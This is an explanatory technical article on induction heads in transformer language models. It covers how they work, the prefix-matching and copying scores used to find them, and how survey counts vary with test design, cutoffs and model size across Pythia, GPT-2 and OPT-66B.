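# Induction heads across language models: how many there are, which layers hold them and how the count changes with model size

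## What an induction head is and what a survey of them measures

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer language model that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A has just appeared again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, which would conclude that B will probably follow A again because it did before.

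Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found induction heads in two-layer toy models (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then followed these heads through the training of 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and argued that they may account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). Other researchers have since scored every head in publicly available models for induction behaviour and reported how many heads show it and in which layers.

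### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Between its input and output, a language model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every position. Each vector starts as an encoding of the token at its position, and each layer adds to it. A layer normally has two parts, an attention block and a small feed-forward network called an MLP. The MLP treats every position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another.

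An attention block consists of several attention heads running in parallel. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 1,024. At each position, a head assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. These weights form the head's attention pattern, a grid with a row for each attending position and a column for each position it can attend to. On repeated text, an induction head's pattern has an easily visible diagonal stripe, because each repeated token attends to the token that followed its earlier copy.

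Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two parts. The query-key part sets the attention pattern. The head computes a query from the vector at the reading position and a key from the vector at every position it could read from, and the better a query and a key match, the larger the weight. The output-value part determines what the head then writes. With x_j for the vector at position j and A_ij for the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds this to the vector at position i:

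h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

The model learns W_V and W_O in training, and the attention weights A_ij depend on two other learned matrices, W_Q and W_K. Because attending and writing use different matrices, a head can attend to the right token and write nothing useful, or copy whatever it attends to while attending to the wrong token. A test for induction heads therefore needs, at least in principle, two measurements, one of where the head attends and one of what it writes.

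### The two-step circuit

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and, some lines later, "Mrs" again. Two heads in different layers cooperate to predict "Dursley".

The first is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Dursley", it adds a record to the vector there that the previous token was "Mrs". The second is the induction head, in a later layer. At the second "Mrs", its query encodes the current token. Its keys draw on the records left by the previous-token head, so the best match is at "Dursley", and the induction head attends there. Its output-value part then copies the attended token by raising that token's logit. Elhage and colleagues call this link K-composition, because the later head builds its keys (K) from what the earlier one wrote. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to the first token of the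 text and adds almost nothing.

The rule hurts prediction when a pattern breaks. Olsson and colleagues ran a model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". During the short part of training when induction heads formed, the model got much better at predicting the repeated phrase "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

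This account fits real induction heads only partly, even in small models. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model without MLPs. They later corrected one diagram after finding a bug in their code, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the account more quantitatively in a comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Its researchers replaced each head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to prediction survived. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the preceding token kept 99%. For the induction head, the simple rule (attend to exact A B ... A matches, otherwise to the first token) kept about 65%, and adding matches on two preceding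 tokens kept another 10%.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a second mechanism for the same behaviour, which they call "pointer-arithmetic". An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position. The induction head adds one to that position and attends there, to B. This works only if the model adds position information to the vectors that the layers share, as GPT-2 does. Models with rotary position encoding do not, because they use position only when a head compares queries with keys. Two heads with the same attention pattern may therefore use different mechanisms, and a test of behaviour alone will not distinguish them.

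### Why one layer is not enough

In the first layer, the score a head gives to a token depends only on that token, the current token and their positions. The vector at "Dursley" does not yet contain the information that "Mrs" came before it, so a first-layer head cannot favor tokens that followed an earlier copy of the current token.

One-layer models rely on cruder rules, which Elhage and colleagues call "skip-trigrams", of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Many of these rules copy earlier tokens. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads tended to raise the probability of whatever token they attended to. But where the heads attend depends on fixed statistics about which tokens tend to go together, not on what happened earlier in the particular text.

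Olsson and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the architecture so that each head could blend the key of every token with the key of the token before it. This gives the head the missing information directly. One-layer models with this change improved sharply at using their context, which ordinary one-layer models never did.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) analyzes a mathematical version of the task. The input is a list of marker-and-bit pairs that ends in a question mark. Exactly one of the markers is also a question mark, and the right answer is the bit that follows it. In a single layer, what each bit contributes to the final position cannot depend on the marker next to it, so the layer has to carry a summary of all the bits, and this summary has to grow with the list. For a text of n tokens, the product of the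 number of heads, the vector length and the number of bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, a constant number of heads and a constant vector length are enough, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers also suffice for induction heads that match on several preceding tokens instead of one.

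The bound is about growth, and it isn't very restrictive at the sizes people train. The small models in Olsson and colleagues' study had 12 heads per layer, vectors of length 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. With 16-bit numbers, the product of heads, vector length and bits is about 147,000, far above 8,192. The argument from what a first-layer head can read is more useful here because it holds at any size. Any survey can use it as a check, since a high induction score for a first-layer head means that something is wrong with the test.

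### The definition by behaviour

Reading a mechanism off the weights becomes much harder once a model has many layers and MLPs. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by what it does on a sequence of random tokens that repeats. The head must have two properties:

- Prefix matching: the head attends back to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

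The test uses random tokens to rule out other explanations. On ordinary text, a model can predict "Obama" after "Barack" because the pair is common in its training data. A plain copying head can also look like an induction head on ordinary text, because it attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, and often one of them does. In a random sequence, no token makes any other more likely, so the model can only use the earlier copy to predict what follows. Such sequences are also unlike anything in the training data, so Elhage and colleagues called them probably the hardest test for these heads.

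Both properties come in degrees. Olsson and colleagues report a continuum of scores, with a clear subset of heads well above chance, so anyone counting induction heads has to choose a cutoff.

Researchers disagree about whether identifying induction heads requires measuring both prefix matching and copying. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses prefix matching alone, on the grounds that a high score is specific to induction heads, while many less relevant heads also copy. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copy, which is consistent with that reasoning. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples build up induction heads, and its tracing worked less well with a prefix-matching measure than with one that covered the whole head. This result concerns training data rather than counts, but it suggests that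 the attention pattern alone leaves out part of what makes an induction head.

The definition also requires an exact repeat, so a score based on it does not measure looser matching. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) scored the heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text and found induction heads in layers throughout the model, with looser matching in the later layers. One head matches on rhyme. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", then copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

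### What a survey does

A survey runs a repeated random sequence through a model, records every head's attention pattern (and what the head writes, if the survey uses the copying score), and scores each head. It then uses a cutoff to separate induction heads from the rest, and reports how many there are and which layers they are in.

To show that a set of heads it had linked to users' opinions were not simply induction heads, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for prefix matching, averaged over 30 random sequences, and for copying. It counted a head as an induction head if it exceeded the 95th percentile on both scores, and seven heads qualified. About 51 heads exceed the 95th percentile on each score, so about 44 of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores failed on copying. If the two scores were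 unrelated, two or three heads would pass both by chance. Seven is more than that, but the count alone doesn't show how much it depends on the rule.

Some surveys score heads without setting a cutoff for which ones count as induction heads. In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda ran one kind of repeated random input through about 40 open models and published a heatmap for each, with one cell per head, so viewers must judge which cells are bright enough to count.

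### Which models, and why

Scoring a head requires reading its attention weights, which outsiders can do only if the developer has published the model. Surveys therefore keep covering the same families: GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Llama, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma, Mistral, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Anthropic's studies of its own models are the main exception. Few surveys cover models with more than 10 billion parameters, though *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) scored every head of OPT-66B.

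Pythia is the most used suite for studying model size and training because its makers built it for that purpose. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public data in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at successive points in training. Among the families the paper compared, GPT-2 offered one checkpoint per model and OPT two. Some Pythia models also have nine more training runs from different random starting weights, which *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used to check whether a finding about heads held across runs.

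The number of heads does not increase steadily with the number of parameters, even within one model family. The figures below combine the tables in Biderman and colleagues with those in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which surveys 12 models.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M | 6 | 48 |
| Pythia | 160M | 12 | 144 |
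| Pythia | 410M | 24 | 384 |
| Pythia | 1B | 16 | 128 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 24 | 384 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia | 6.9B | 32 | 1,024 |
| Pythia | 12B | 36 | 1,440 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 12 | 144 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6B | 48 | 1,200 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 32 | 1,024 |

Pythia-410M has three times as many attention heads as Pythia-1B. A larger model can therefore have fewer induction heads than a smaller one, even if they make up a larger share of its heads, so comparing counts across models also requires each model's total number of heads.

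The surveys cover how many of a model's heads are induction heads, which layers hold them, how both answers change with model size, and how much these results depend on the cutoff for counting a head. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, keep the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score in every model, which comes to one head in Pythia-70M and 24 in GPT-2 XL. This rule works well for finding the layers that hold the strongest heads, but it can't show whether larger models have more induction heads, because it sets the count as a fixed share of all heads.

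## Scoring where a head looks: the prefix-matching score

Any rule that ranks heads, such as keeping the top 2%, needs a score for each head. Most surveys use the prefix-matching score, which many papers call the induction score. It is the average attention a head pays to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token.

The usual test input is a block of N random tokens followed by a second copy of the same block. A token at position t in the second copy has its earlier copy at position t − N, so the token after the earlier copy is at t − N + 1. If a(t, j) is the weight that position t gives to position j, the score is

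PM = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(t, t − N + 1), with t running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) and *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) both use this formula. The formula leaves out the last token of the second block, because the token after its earlier occurrence is in the second block. Other researchers include that token, which makes little difference when the blocks are long.

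Take the input A B C A B C. At the second A, a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the first B. At the second B, it gives 0.6 to the first C. At the second C, it gives 0.7 to the token after the first C, which is the second A. The three values average to 0.7. (The formula above drops the last value, and the average of 0.8 and 0.6 happens to be 0.7 as well.)

A head that attended equally to every position it could read would give these targets weights of 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, an average of 0.21, so a score of 0.7 is only about three times chance on this short input. With two copies of a 50-token block, equal attention would score about 0.014, and 0.7 would be about 50 times chance.

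### Which token is the target

Papers don't always describe the target the same way. Olsson and colleagues define prefix matching as attention to earlier tokens "that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". Read literally, this means the token before the earlier copy of the current token, which would be X in the text X A B ... A. A correction in September 2022 introduced this wording in place of "preceded by the current token". The older phrase was better, because the target is B, which comes just after the earlier A.

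Their A B ... A example clearly shows that the reading position is the second A and the target is the first B. This agrees with the rest of their definition, in which the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next.

Later work repeats the confusion. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) first defines the target as a token identical to the one the model should generate next, which is B. It then describes the score as the average weight each token places on its "immediately preceding occurrence", which is the earlier A. Code that followed the second description would score a different kind of head.

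### What the test input does to the score

Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common. They repeat the block four times, put a start token in front and average over 10 such inputs. Yin and Steinhardt use 50 tokens in two copies, average over 1,000 inputs, then divide by the total attention mass to get a number between 0 and 1. Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 common tokens in two copies to score models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families.

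Many recent papers use inputs close to a start token followed by two copies of 50 random tokens. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* averages over 40 such inputs, and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* uses the same layout.

The last two columns below follow from each recipe by arithmetic. A perfect head puts all its attention on valid targets.

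| Study | Test input | Start token in the written recipe | Score of a perfect head | Score of even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 tokens, 4 copies | yes | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 50 tokens, 2 copies | no | 1 | 0.014 |
| *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* | 50 tokens, 2 copies | yes | 1 | 0.014 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 tokens, 2 copies | no | 1 | 0.0007 |

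**Number of copies.** The maximum score for Olsson and colleagues is 0.5 because they use four copies. A token in the last copy has three valid targets, one in each earlier copy, but the attention weights at any one position add up to 1, so a head can't give full attention to all three. Across the second, third and fourth copies there are 25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 150 pairs of reading position and target. These copies have 75 reading positions, so the weights on all the pairs add up to at most 75, and their average can't exceed 75 / 150 = 0.5.

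*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) also uses four copies, but it sums each token's attention over all its valid targets before averaging, so the same head scores 1. The ranking of heads may barely change under the two rules, but a fixed cutoff would mean something quite different.

The normalisation in Yin and Steinhardt raises a similar problem. Dividing by the total attention mass gives the ordinary average if that total covers only the 50 reading positions in the second copy, but makes every score half as large if it covers all 100 positions.

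A longer input lowers the chance level, but it can also lower the score of a real induction head, because attention is split among more positions. Suppose a match makes a position's weight 148 times that of any other position (a difference of 5 before the softmax). With 100 readable positions, the target gets 148/(148 + 99), or 0.60, of the attention. With 2,000, it gets 0.07. The score drops less for a head that puts a larger relative weight on the match, but the same head can still score very differently on short and long tests.

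Some of the scores in Bajaj and colleagues are hard to interpret. Their averages over all heads in a model range from 0.26 to 0.54. The base version of Mistral-7B averages 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If these scores were raw attention weights, as the formula in the paper implies, nearly every head in that model would put about half its attention on one token out of as many as 2,000. Previous-token heads and heads that attend mostly to the first token can't do that. The reported scores probably include some rescaling that the formula leaves out. They may still rank the heads within each model correctly, but they shouldn't be compared with scores from other studies.

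Researchers usually restrict which random tokens they draw. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* takes tokens from the middle of the vocabulary to avoid special tokens. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* drops the most frequent 4% and the least frequent 4% of tokens, and requires the 50 tokens to be distinct.

That requirement matters more for long blocks. If a token appears twice within a block, a head has two places to match and may split its attention. In a block of 50 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of any repeat is about 2%. A block of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten repeated pairs on average.

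*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* scored the heads of SpiritLM, a model that processes both text and speech, on text tokens, speech tokens and a mixture of the two. The scores were distributed similarly across the heads in all three cases, but their size varied with the type of token.

Token frequency seems to matter most in very small models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) tested five Pythia models on a copying task with tokens from different frequency bands. Pythia-70M completed the pattern 30% of the time with the rarest tokens in the main comparison and 67% of the time with the most common. The four larger models reached at least 93% in every band.

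An induction head that finds no match usually attends to the first token, as Redwood Research also saw in its *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. A start token gives this attention a neutral place to go.

Olsson and colleagues warn that without a start token, some heads that do prefix matching on real text get "anomalously low scores" on the test sequences. They acknowledge in a footnote that they left out the token in their own copying test. Yin and Steinhardt, and also Bajaj and colleagues, write out sequences that begin directly with a random token. If their code doesn't add a start token, their rankings may miss some real induction heads.

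In a repeated block, the match gets longer with each token. At the tenth token of the second copy, the last ten tokens all agree with the first copy. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) removes this help by using sequences in which only one token matches. Each of its 2,000 sequences has 256 tokens and consists of filler with a single A B in it and a second A at the very end.

In a real model, attention can depend strongly on the length of the match. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in Mistral-7B over 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. Averaged over all heads, a position after a two-token match drew more than twice the attention of a position after a one-token match, and a three-token match drew still more. In some heads, attention was about ten times higher after a two-token match than after a one-token match. A head like that could score well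 on a repeated block and poorly on Xu's input, so the two tests could count different heads without either being wrong.

### Selectivity

Xu also reports the result on a different scale. Selectivity divides a head's attention to the target by what uniform attention would give it:

selectivity = attention ÷ 1/(T − k) = attention × (T − k)

T is the number of tokens in the context and k is the number of target positions. Xu's main cutoff for induction heads is 50×. With 256 tokens and one target, T − k is 255, so 50× corresponds to attention of 50/255, or about 0.2.

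The same attention of 0.2 in a context of 101 tokens (a start token and two copies of 50) has a selectivity of only about 20×, and a head would need attention of 0.5 to reach 50×. In an input of 2,000 tokens, 0.2 would be almost 400×, and attention of 0.025 would be enough for 50×. A multiple therefore means little without the context length, and a 50× cutoff requires different amounts of attention in different setups.

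The formula also caps selectivity in Xu's test at 255×, because attention can't exceed 1. But the formula as written can't produce the values of 10⁶ to 10⁷ that Xu reports for some previous-token heads. Xu may instead have divided by the average attention that the head gives to the other positions, which may be close to zero. In that case, 50× would correspond to attention of about 0.16 instead of 0.2.

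That version would have the advantage of not changing with length for the idealised head in the length example. That head gives its match 148 times as much attention as any other position, so the ratio is 148 at every length. The ratio would not stay constant for real heads, since many of them put a lot of attention on the first token.

### Scoring attention to the earlier copy itself

A head that attends from the second A to the first A, instead of to B, is a duplicate-token head. The `head_detector` module in TransformerLens, the library that Yin and Steinhardt used, has separate patterns for induction heads and duplicate-token heads. Xu also treats them as separate classes.

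Bayat Makou and colleagues use the name "induction score" for the duplicate-token measure. Their input has five random tokens, a target token, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. Their score is the attention from the last token to its own earlier copy, which is one position before the target. An ideal induction head would score zero because it puts all its attention on the target. They point out this difference and measure attention to the target separately.

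The two measures give very different counts. The five models, from Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, have 1,088 heads. The duplicate-token rule labels about 27 of them as induction heads, between 1.8% and 6.2% of the heads in each model. The standard target with a cutoff of 0.15 gives 100. In Pythia-1.4B, the counts are about 7 and 25. Part of the gap may arise because the duplicate-token label also depends on how strongly a head shows other patterns, such as attention to the previous token.

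Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the two ways of classifying heads agree for 86.9% of heads. That figure covers every label, including heads that attend to the first token and heads with no dominant pattern. Most heads fall into those two groups under either definition of induction, which raises the agreement. The remaining 13.1% would be about 143 of the 1,088 heads, several times the number with the duplicate-token induction label, so the overall agreement doesn't show that the duplicate-token score finds the right heads.

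The weights provide some evidence that the 100 heads counted under the standard target are induction heads. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that these heads are linked to earlier previous-token heads in the way the two-step circuit requires, and more strongly than other heads in the same layers are.

A duplicate-token head doesn't need the induction circuit, because a single layer has all the information required to match the current token with earlier copies of it. A survey that scores attention to the earlier copy, instead of to the token after it, can therefore find "induction heads" in the first layer, where real ones can't exist.

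### Scores from the weights

All these scores depend on the input, so some researchers have tried to find induction heads from the model's weights. Olsson and colleagues look for evidence of a link to an earlier previous-token head. Their calculation has four steps:

1. For each head in an earlier layer, measure how much it attends to the previous token on an example text.
2. Combine the weights of that head with those of the head under test. The result is a matrix W that gives, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the tested head would match one as the current token with the other as the token before the target.
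3. Add up these matrices, giving more weight to the earlier heads that behave most like previous-token heads.
4. Take the trace of the total, which is the sum of its diagonal entries.

The diagonal entries are for pairs in which the two tokens are the same, so a large positive trace means the head prefers places where the preceding token equals the current one, which is prefix matching. Only the first step needs any text. The measure is undefined for heads in the first layer, which have no earlier heads to read from.

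In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that the trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score. This is good evidence that the score detects the intended mechanism in those models. The evidence is weaker for larger models, where a head can also get the information through MLPs or longer chains of heads.

The trace also covers only one version of the mechanism, in which the query comes straight from the current token and the earlier head changes the key. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes two-layer models in which the earlier head changes the query instead (Q-composition). That earlier head is a duplicate-token head, as in the pointer-arithmetic mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. An induction head of this kind could have a perfect prefix-matching score and a trace near zero.

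*Some common confusion about induction heads* notes that even heads that fit the standard account also use other paths through the model, and that it is unclear what those paths do.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes a measure that needs no text at all. It applies to models with rotary position encoding, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before comparing them. The measure, ρ, is the amount by which this rotation changes a head's matching rule:

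ρ = average over distances Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² ÷ ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²

R(Δ) is the rotation for two tokens Δ positions apart, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. The double bars stand for the size of a matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average is over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the model's context length. If ρ is zero, none of these distances affects how the head matches tokens.

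Induction heads should have a low ρ, because they look for a matching token wherever it is. Bento compared ρ with the induction score on repeated random sequences in four models:

| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation of ρ with the induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of heads by ρ |
| TinyLlama | 1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
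| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral | 7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

The negative correlation holds in all four models, but it isn't strong enough to identify induction heads by itself. The lowest 30% of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads contains about 300 heads, and only ten of them are in the top ten. The correlation also covers all heads, including the many with scores near chance, so it partly reflects the order of heads that don't do induction.

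Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. The evidence that it is necessary comes from the ten strongest heads in each of four models, so a weaker induction head could still have a high ρ. It is not sufficient because any head that matches on content regardless of distance could also have a low ρ, and a duplicate-token head is a likely example. ρ also doesn't measure whether an earlier layer supplies the information about the previous token, or what the head writes.

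Two heads with identical attention patterns can also have different values of ρ, because adding the same amount to all of a position's matching scores leaves its attention unchanged but can change ρ. Bento argues that ordinary training discourages such differences because it penalises large weights. All four models use rotary encoding and have no bias terms. ρ can't be used on GPT-2, which adds position information to the vectors themselves.

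## Scoring what a head writes: the copying score

The prefix-matching score and ρ both concern where a head attends, so a head can have a perfect prefix-matching score and still lower the probability of the token it attends to. The copying score is meant to detect such heads.

### The procedure

Olsson and colleagues run the model on 25 random tokens without repeating them. The head has no earlier copy to find, so the test measures what it writes wherever it happens to attend. The score takes five steps:

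1. Take the vector that the head adds at a position and multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vectors into logits. This gives the head's direct effect on every token's logit.
2. Subtract the mean effect, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.
3. Set negative values to zero, which keeps only the tokens that the head raises by more than average.
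4. Divide the value for the attended token by the total for all the tokens in the sample.
5. Rescale this share to run from −1 to 1, and average over 10 sequences.

Olsson and colleagues added step 3 to the write-up in September 2022, so code based on the earlier text may leave it out.

Suppose the sample has only five tokens, A to E, and the head attends to B. Here are three possible heads:

| What the head does | Effect on the logits of A, B, C, D, E | After steps 2 and 3 | Share for B | Score |
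|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies B | 1, 7, 3, 1, −2 | 0, 5, 1, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Lowers B | 2, −6, 1, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Leaves B alone and raises other tokens | 2, 0, −2, 1, −1 | 2, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last two heads get the same score, although only one of them works against B, because step 3 discards the difference. If a head's output has nothing to do with the token it attends to, that token gets about 1/25 of the total increase on average, so a neutral score is about −0.9 rather than zero. Requiring a positive score is a demanding test because more than half of the total increase must go to the attended token.

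The example rescales the share, which runs from 0 to 1, by doubling it and subtracting 1. Olsson and colleagues give the unscaled value a range of 0 to 0.5, possibly because their code counts the attended token twice in the denominator. Counting it twice would raise the first head's score from 0.67 to 0.82 but leave the order of the heads the same.

The score also measures only the head's direct effect on the logits. It excludes any effect that depends on later layers processing the head's output.

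### The check against the weights

In a model without MLPs, we can tell from the weights alone whether a head copies. The matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix, gives the effect that attending to each token has on every token's logit. A positive eigenvalue of this matrix means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture, which is copying.

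Olsson and colleagues divide the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. In their small attention-only models, this ratio correlated well with the copying score. It doesn't carry over directly to models with MLPs, because heads there read vectors that earlier MLPs have already changed.

### How the two scores relate

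Olsson and colleagues also plotted the copying score against the prefix-matching score. Heads with a positive prefix-matching score were more likely to have a positive copying score, especially if their prefix-matching score was high. The distribution was sharper in the small models than in the full-size ones. For models with more than 100 heads, the plots show a sample of 100 weighted toward heads with high prefix-matching scores, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of all heads does both prefix matching and copying.

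This suggests that attention is a good stand-in for the full definition near the top of the ranking, especially in small models. It is less reliable further down and in large models, which is a problem for surveys because most cutoffs fall below the very top.

### Heads that match prefixes and suppress the token

Olsson and colleagues began to see a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores in their two models with more than 16 layers, one with 24 layers and 2.7 billion parameters and the other with 40 layers and 13 billion. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads, did not count them as induction heads and left them unexplained. A survey that scored heads only on their attention patterns would count them as induction heads.

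A negative score doesn't prove that these heads lower the attended token, because it can also come from a head that writes something unrelated. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *Copy Suppression*, where they worked out what one such head, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), does in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict that a token from the text will appear again, L10H7 attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and L10H7 lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

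This is why a suppression head passes a test for prefix matching. On a repeated random block, induction heads in earlier layers predict B at the second A. The suppression head attends to earlier occurrences of whatever token the model is currently predicting, so it attends to B in the first copy. Its attention pattern has the same diagonal stripe as an induction head's, but the mechanism is different and the effect is the opposite.

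McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this account in the head's weights. They replaced the token vectors in the eigenvalue-style matrix with the output of the first MLP, which is closer to what later heads in GPT-2 read. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is predicting a token, the head matches that token better than any other. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

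McDougall and colleagues also scored heads from several model families on two tests. One measured how strongly a head works against the correct next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. The other measured how strongly it suppresses a name that earlier layers have predicted, using sentences that name two people, repeat one name and should end with the other (John and Mary go shopping, and Mary hands some milk to John). Among heads with positive scores on both tests, the two scores correlated strongly, and L10H7 scored highest in GPT-2 small on both. Pythia models also have copy-suppressing heads, though with weaker effects. Copy suppression is therefore a likely explanation for the heads in the Anthropic models, which McDougall and colleagues didn't test.

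Copy-suppression heads don't require a deep model, since GPT-2 small has them with only 12 layers. Whether they matter more as models grow is unclear. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared six Pythia sizes and found that these heads suppress less in the larger models during normal operation, so the problem they pose for surveys may not get steadily worse with size. This is consistent with Olsson and colleagues, who reported that a few such heads exist in large models but not how strongly they act.

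Suppression also seems to develop after copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026, *Copying Before Suppression*) followed three Pythia models through training on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Early on, the models wrongly prefer the repeated name. In Pythia-160M at training step 2,000, the head that later does most to suppress that name puts less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. A thousand steps later it puts 85% there. Dahiya and Blondin chose these heads by their effect on names, not on random tokens. If the same timing holds for random tokens, a survey that identifies induction heads by attention alone would include fewer suppression heads at an early checkpoint than in the finished model.

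### OPT-66B

The largest model in this literature is OPT-66B, which has 64 layers of 72 heads, or 4,608 heads in all. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal and colleagues computed both scores for each head, with several changes to the method. They averaged over 100 sequences of different lengths instead of 10 sequences of 25 tokens. The copying sequences had 100 to 892 tokens, all distinct. They took the attended token to be the one with the most attention, converted logits to probabilities before subtracting the mean, and compared the attended token only with tokens the head could read at that position. They also left the final share on a scale from 0 to 1, so their copying scores aren't comparable with those of Olsson and colleagues.

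A few heads had high prefix-matching scores, all from layer 31 upward. Many more had high copying scores, the vast majority of them in layer 41 or above. Bansal and colleagues concluded that only a few heads scored high on both and could plausibly be induction heads. They didn't set a cutoff, so the study gives no count.

The copying heads may appear late in the model partly because of how the test works. Heads near the end of the model write almost directly into the logits, while the output of a head in layer 31 passes through 33 more layers. A middle-layer head that contributes to copying indirectly would get a low copying score.

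Bansal and colleagues then asked whether the heads that matter for real tasks are the ones with high scores. They estimated each head's importance on 14 language tasks, such as question answering and commonsense reasoning, from how sensitive the model's loss was to the head's output. They also summed the prefix-matching and copying scores separately over all heads to get the model's total capacity for each. They removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and tracked how much of each total remained.

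Much of the prefix-matching total remained after the least important 20% of heads were removed, and it began to fall sharply only after 40%, while the copying total fell quickly and steadily from the start. So unimportant heads contribute little prefix matching but a fair amount of copying. Heads that mattered when the prompt contained worked examples also generally had higher prefix-matching scores than heads that mattered without examples.

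The totals fell more slowly at first for HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending to a passage) and ReCoRD (reading comprehension) than for OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Bansal and colleagues took this to mean that some tasks depend on induction heads more than others.

### Whether attention alone is enough

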